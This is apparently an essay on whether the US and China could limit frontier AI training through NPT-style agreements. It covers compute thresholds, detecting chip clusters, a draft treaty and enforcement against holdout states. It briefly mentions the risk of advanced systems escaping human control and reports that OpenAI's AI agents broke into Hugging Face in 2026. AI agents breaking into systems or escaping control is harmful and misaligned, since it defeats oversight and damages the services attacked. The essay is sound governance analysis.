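A lower threshold only delays the same problem a little, because better algorithms and data keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Estimates of the rate vary widely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, use a threefold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly reduction at about sixfold.

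At the sixfold rate, a task that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶/6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years from now. An H100 can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so finishing the task in 90 days would require about 32,000 of these chips now and about 890 in two years. The table gives the results for other rates, assuming 1,000 watts per chip and excluding cooling.

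| Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| **3 times** | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.6 megawatts |
| **6 times** | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 0.9 megawatts |
| **16 times** | 3.9 × 10²³ | 130 | 130 kilowatts |
| **60 times** | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 | 9 kilowatts |

The last two rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at how much less computing later models needed to match earlier ones between 2023 and 2025. A reader objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used far more computing than they needed. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the best methods improve 60-fold a year, but it matters less for a third state trying to catch up, which can save computing by avoiding the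 leaders' waste as well as by using their discoveries.

At a sixfold yearly gain, a limit of 10²⁵ would stop covering the task in this example after about fifteen months, and a limit of 10²⁴ after about two years and seven months. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually apply to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms too. The NPT does not restrict nuclear science in this way. Nuclear technology also improved, but no design improvement lets a country make a bomb without kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium.

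backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" models need not include the strongest. If one of the strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. He is right that a limit can work for longer if dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a factor of three extends the limit by only about seven months.

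### What inspectors could find

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide. The 32,000 chips in the example would use about as much electricity as 25,000 American homes and need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI was able to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because the country's infrastructure is opaque.

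The 890 chips would be much easier to disguise. They would need less than a megawatt and could sit in one corner of a data centre used mostly for other work. The United States alone has 5,427 data centres, by Stanford HAI's count. An inspector who found the chips would still have to work out whether they were training a new model or running an existing one.

Smuggling despite American export controls gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Some seem to have gone through third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Customers in China can also rent chips in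 other countries over the internet, which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates because no chip enters China.

Scher and colleagues propose banning groups of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. IAEA inspectors also need access, but enrichment leaves microscopic uranium particles that they can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, whereas a data centre leaves no comparable trace once its operators have erased its records.

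### Companies, and the money they make

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programs of the 1960s, so a government that signed the NPT was making a promise about its own conduct. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would restrain these companies only through national laws, which the companies can lobby against or challenge in court.

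Andrade thinks the small number of developers makes a rule easier to negotiate. Perhaps two dozen organizations in the two countries do the most advanced work, and each government can summon the heads of its own. American trade restrictions on China, by contrast, involved some 50,000 exporters. Andrade is probably right for now. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, so many other companies could take up the work as it gets cheaper.

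AI is also much more profitable than a bomb. According to Epoch AI, companies are already investing almost $1 trillion a year in it. In the earlier example from Verdier's model, a state needed a reward of 2 to give up a bomb that cost 2 to build. If building brings in 1 instead of costing 2, the reward rises to 5. If inspectors miss a fifth of cheaters, the sanction needed to deter cheating also rises, from 1.75 to 2.5.

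How much a state gives up depends on what the rule forbids. A ban on only the largest training runs would leave most of the AI industry unaffected, and many countries could earn more by using foreign models than by building their own. The NPT made a similar distinction when it allowed reactors and prohibited bombs. That distinction is harder to make with AI, because a model that is good at writing software may also be good at breaking into it.

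### Who has to stop first?

The NPT let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union kept expanding its arsenal for almost two decades after signing. Both superpowers could therefore restrain other countries without giving up anything they already had.

Many proposals for restraining AI would have the two leading countries stop first. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training above 10²⁴ operations and monitors training above 10²². Developers in both countries have already passed the proposed ban's threshold: the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and the American model gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI.

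Narrower plans also start with the leaders. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work would count if governments or companies limited the compute used to improve AI.

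Whether the two leading countries need to stop depends on where the danger is. If the main worry is that terrorists or hostile governments will build or misuse powerful models, limits on everyone else could do a lot of good, and the arrangement would be fairly close to the NPT. If the worry is that the most capable systems will escape human control, the danger appears first in the United States and China. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, a US company, so rules for other countries would not have prevented the break-in.

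Other countries would still matter if the United States and China stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to restrain themselves and then press other countries to stop, while the superpowers of the 1960s only had to press other countries. They negotiated limits on their own weapons separately, and those negotiations were much more fragile, as the Soviet walkout of 1983 showed.

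## How could the United States and China enforce AI limits on other states?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would stop their own largest AI training runs and then prevent everyone else from continuing theirs. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. It also describes what would happen to a country that refused to join.

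### A treaty run by two governments

The two governments would form an Executive Council, and every council decision would need the consent of both. They could add members later. A technical body would do the daily work, subject to either government's veto. The other parties could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Ordinary members would have even less say than the superpowers gave them in the 1968 NPT, under which an amendment needs the support of a majority of all the parties.

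Under the draft, countries could keep using existing AI models. To train a new one with more than 10²² operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Above 10²⁴, it would need a special exemption. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, which is partly why the draft allows groups of up to sixteen chips without monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to move all larger groups into declared facilities.

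Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, so they outline six stages. The first two are joint declarations, secure communication channels and yearly confidential reports on the most powerful systems. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons belongs in the first stage, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second. In the third, the two governments would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Other countries would face enforcement only from the fourth stage, when the treaty takes effect.

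### What a country would lose by refusing

A country that stayed out of the agreement could not normally buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from any party. It could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would watch how it used the chips. The parties could also cut off those rentals and its access to AI models over the internet. If there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence, they could impose sanctions, freeze assets and deny visas. As a last resort, any party could seize its chips, or sabotage or bomb its data centres.

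The draft treats unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, now a fairly ordinary commercial model, exceeded the upper limit, so a country could in principle face an attack for training a similar model.

Two clauses closely resemble the private understanding that Coe and Vaynman attribute to the superpowers. In one, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by the others against such work in countries outside the treaty. In the other, the parties promise not to retaliate when one of them uses force within the treaty's rules. The United States and China would therefore publicly promise not to shield their client states, which the NPT never required of anyone.

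But the council's rules also let either power protect a favoured country from surprise inspections, which need the consent of both. The other power could then use force on its own, because no party needs the council's permission to do so. The council could condemn the action afterwards only if the power that took it agreed. A dispute over one data centre could easily become a confrontation between the two powers.

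Leaving the AI agreement would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face attack afterwards.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect much less from treaties. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other was complying. They expect each great power to deter the others by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might escape control or give its owner dominance. The methods range from spying and corrupting a training run to missile strikes on data centres.

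Their plan relies on cooperation mainly against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that all nations share an interest in keeping AI chips away from them, as they did with uranium. Governments would track the chips, protect the most advanced models from theft and encourage companies to block malicious uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests withholding training methods and data as well.

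Hendrycks and colleagues compare such limits with the NPT, which they say united powers to keep nuclear material from terrorists. That is a little misleading, because the superpowers negotiated the treaty mainly to stop states, above all West Germany, from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and China could agree completely about terrorists and still disagree about every government they might want to restrict.

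There is some evidence of the narrower interest in keeping AI models from non-state actors. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for doing so, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

A prosperous country with its own data centres doesn't fit this strategy well, because it isn't a pariah and probably can't deter a great power by threatening sabotage of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. For a country that can't strike back, this would be coercion, and either great power could do it without the other's agreement unless the other came to the country's defence.

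### One country refuses

A hypothetical mid-sized country has 20,000 H100s in its own data centres. It buys its chips from American companies, has some American protection and sells a large share of its exports to China. The United States and China announce a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and the country declines to accept it.

Finding the chips would be fairly easy. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000. The harder problem is that the country already has the chips it needs. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the country could pass the limit in a day and a half and finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under five months. Cutting off new chips would have little effect until the old ones wore out or became outdated, which takes a few years. The country might also have stockpiled chips before the rule took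 effect, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns governments could do.

So most of the early pressure would have to come from other things.

| | Washington could withhold | Beijing could withhold | Could the other replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Nvidia's chips and, with allied help, chipmaking machines | Huawei's chips | China hardly at all for now, the United States easily |
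| **Cloud access** | Rented computing in American data centres | Rented computing in Chinese data centres | The United States easily, China partly |
| **Models** | The best private models | Online access and future open-weight models | Largely, and published models stay available |
| **Trade** | Its market and banking system | Its market and rare earths | Partly |
| **Protection** | A security guarantee and arms | Arms and its Security Council veto | Slowly, if at all |

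There is good evidence that the American government can quickly cut off foreign access to American AI models, though American companies and their customers suffer too. MacCarthy and Schonander describe how it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

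Some invented numbers show what Chinese shielding would do. Suppose the country gains 8 by refusing the limit, and Washington withholds everything it can.

| | Cost to the country | Part that China replaces | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Cloud access and models** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Trade** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Protection** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 12 | 6 | 6 |

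If China stays out, the country loses 12 and gains 8 by refusing, so it gives in. If China offsets half of that loss, the country loses only 6 and holds out. The United States could still win it over with a reward worth at least 2, but China could then improve its own offer. In this example, the United States needs China only to stay out, not to apply pressure.

Chinese pressure would be even more vulnerable to American shielding. A country under pressure from Beijing could turn to Washington for trade, protection, and the advanced chips that China can't yet supply in quantity. China may close that gap. If Chinese companies could replace 3 of the 4 points' worth of chips, a country that defied Washington would lose 4 points instead of 6.

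Both powers would have a commercial reason to abandon joint enforcement. Chinese laboratories already sell online access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to China Focus. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) quotes a White House adviser who wants American models running on American hardware "all over the world". A country that refused the limits would be a customer both sides wanted, much as India was for reactors in the 1950s.

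The same China Focus essay draws on the political scientist William Norris, who thinks economic pressure works under three conditions. The sanctioning state must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have nowhere else to buy, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The second condition fails if another country shields the target by supplying it. Whether the third is met depends on how threatened the target feels. Giving up large training runs while keeping existing models may be a small concession for a country that mostly wants better software. A government that thinks its survival depends on having its own advanced AI probably won't give in to any economic threat.

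### Who would join, and at what price

No government has had to respond to a rule like this, so sorting countries into Verdier's three tiers involves a lot of guesswork.

| | Possible members | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing joiners** | Most countries with few chips and no major AI developer | They give up little, keep existing models and may fear what others build |
| **Side deals over chips** | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | They would lose sales, and each could hold up enforcement |
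| **Side deals over status or industry** | Britain, France, India, the United Arab Emirates | They want their own AI industry or a real say in the rules |
| **Holdouts** | North Korea, Iran, perhaps Russia | They distrust Washington and have less to lose from its sanctions |

Countries that make AI chips would need large side deals, because the council could limit the world's yearly production of those chips. Taiwan's status is also a problem. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections and considers itself bound by the NPT's principles without being treated as a party. Beijing would have to tolerate this arrangement for chipmaking, the industry it most wants to control.

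A seat on the council might satisfy India or France. Scher and colleagues leave the membership open. They accept that permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, will join only if it serves their interests. But each new seat adds a veto, which would make inspections easier to block.

Another inducement is to let more countries share the benefits of AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the scenario's principles is that companies in several countries should reach comparable levels of ability. That might attract middle powers, but it would also increase the number of countries able to break away from the agreement.

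Barnett expects each power to bring in its own allies. He thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force could deal with a few states that refuse, unless those states have many untracked chips. He also worries that fewer countries may be clearly aligned with either power in future. He therefore suggests renting computing power to small buyers instead of selling them chips, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres that governments can monitor.

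Failure to enforce AI limits could also be more serious than failure under the NPT, which has survived four nuclear-armed states outside it. Scher and colleagues regard a single country building superintelligence as comparable to a large nuclear war. If they are right, the mixed form of the collusion theory is not very reassuring, because willing compliance by 190 countries wouldn't make up for one country determined to build it. A narrower effort to keep hacking or bioweapons tools scarce could tolerate a few failures.

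### Would China sign and cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They say China is behind in AI and would gain by slowing everyone else down. They also think verification is close to impossible, since the same model can draft a legal document or a phishing campaign.

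Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, each power would run its own intelligence effort and have inspectors inside the other's data centres, so the United States would not have to rely on Chinese good faith. The Cold War offers some support for this approach, since two governments that distrusted each other accepted hundreds of on-site inspections under the START treaty. Checking whether a large cluster is training a new model is also much easier than judging every use of an existing one. But Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Detection will become less certain as better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

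Detection also has to come early enough to allow a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if the two countries keep adding computing power during a pause, a secret project can catch up to the paused frontier sooner, even though the gap in ability hasn't changed. A treaty that was safe at first might therefore become unsafe within a few years.

An arrangement closer to the NPT, which restrained only third states, would avoid much of this. But China could cheat by secretly supplying a client state, and rented computing power is easier to hide than a shipment of reactors. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organizations had sought access to restricted American chips through the cloud.

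That evidence also counts against their own plan, which is for the United States to deny advanced AI to China and its partners and press American allies to help. They cite estimates that American control of the key technologies will last five to ten years, and think good enforcement could make it last ten. But the same leaks would weaken this policy, and China would have every reason to widen them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also questions how much the United States can rely on its allies. He doubts that ASML would enforce American sanctions after a Chinese takeover of Taiwan, given the poor state of transatlantic relations.

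### Is a modest exchange all they can manage?

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the two governments to share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of technical risks. They think each side should adopt safety measures for its own reasons, as both did with human control of nuclear weapons, rather than negotiate them. They would keep chip controls, open-weight models and access to American models off the agenda, which excludes most of the tools in the refusal case.

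There is a strong case that the United States and China will not agree on AI limits soon. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade complaints. Werbach doubts that either power will give up its own use of AI for cyberattacks or for recruiting spies. Ferguson favours a détente based on AI arms control, modelled partly on Cold War limits on proliferation, but in June 2026 he too saw little sign of an agreement.

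Supporters of a stronger deal can answer that modest cooperation sometimes grows. Seaborg's dealings with Soviet officials at the IAEA convinced him that Moscow would accept safeguards, and the two governments had a draft treaty within three years. Even MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines might come later, once there is some trust. But the superpowers already both feared a West German bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the work of the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, who argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. He thinks an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability requires. Technical meetings could help them reach it, but nothing in the record since 2024 shows that they have done so.

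### Rules made by two countries for everyone else

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that control by a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint many countries have also made about the NPT. Middle powers could respond by pooling or hiding their chips, or by paying researchers to find methods that need fewer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the NPT and the IAEA as a model because they combine legal commitments with independent inspection. Inspectors who represented the United States and China would have a weaker claim to independence.

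The best reply is that the draft would limit American and Chinese companies too, whereas the NPT let the superpowers keep building bombs. But the two governments could change these limits or approve exemptions without anyone else's consent. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the danger and see both powers leading, but this is mostly hope. In 1967 and 1968 the superpowers had to rewrite much of their NPT draft to win support, and India still refused.

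### What if the country is a friend?

The United States made exceptions for Israel and Pakistan when it had more urgent aims, and both it and China would be tempted to do the same with AI. Washington might excuse a country that hosted US bases, and Beijing might excuse one that sold it oil. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule elsewhere. That seems reasonable, but Carter's government made an exception for Pakistan even though it was worried about a Pakistani bomb.

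The draft would let either power act alone against the other's friend. This would make an exemption less secure than the one Israel got in 1969. It would also require Beijing to accept an American attack on a Chinese client's data centre as legitimate enforcement, or Washington to accept the reverse. Khrushchev showed no interest in joint action against China even in 1963, when he and Mao were already enemies.
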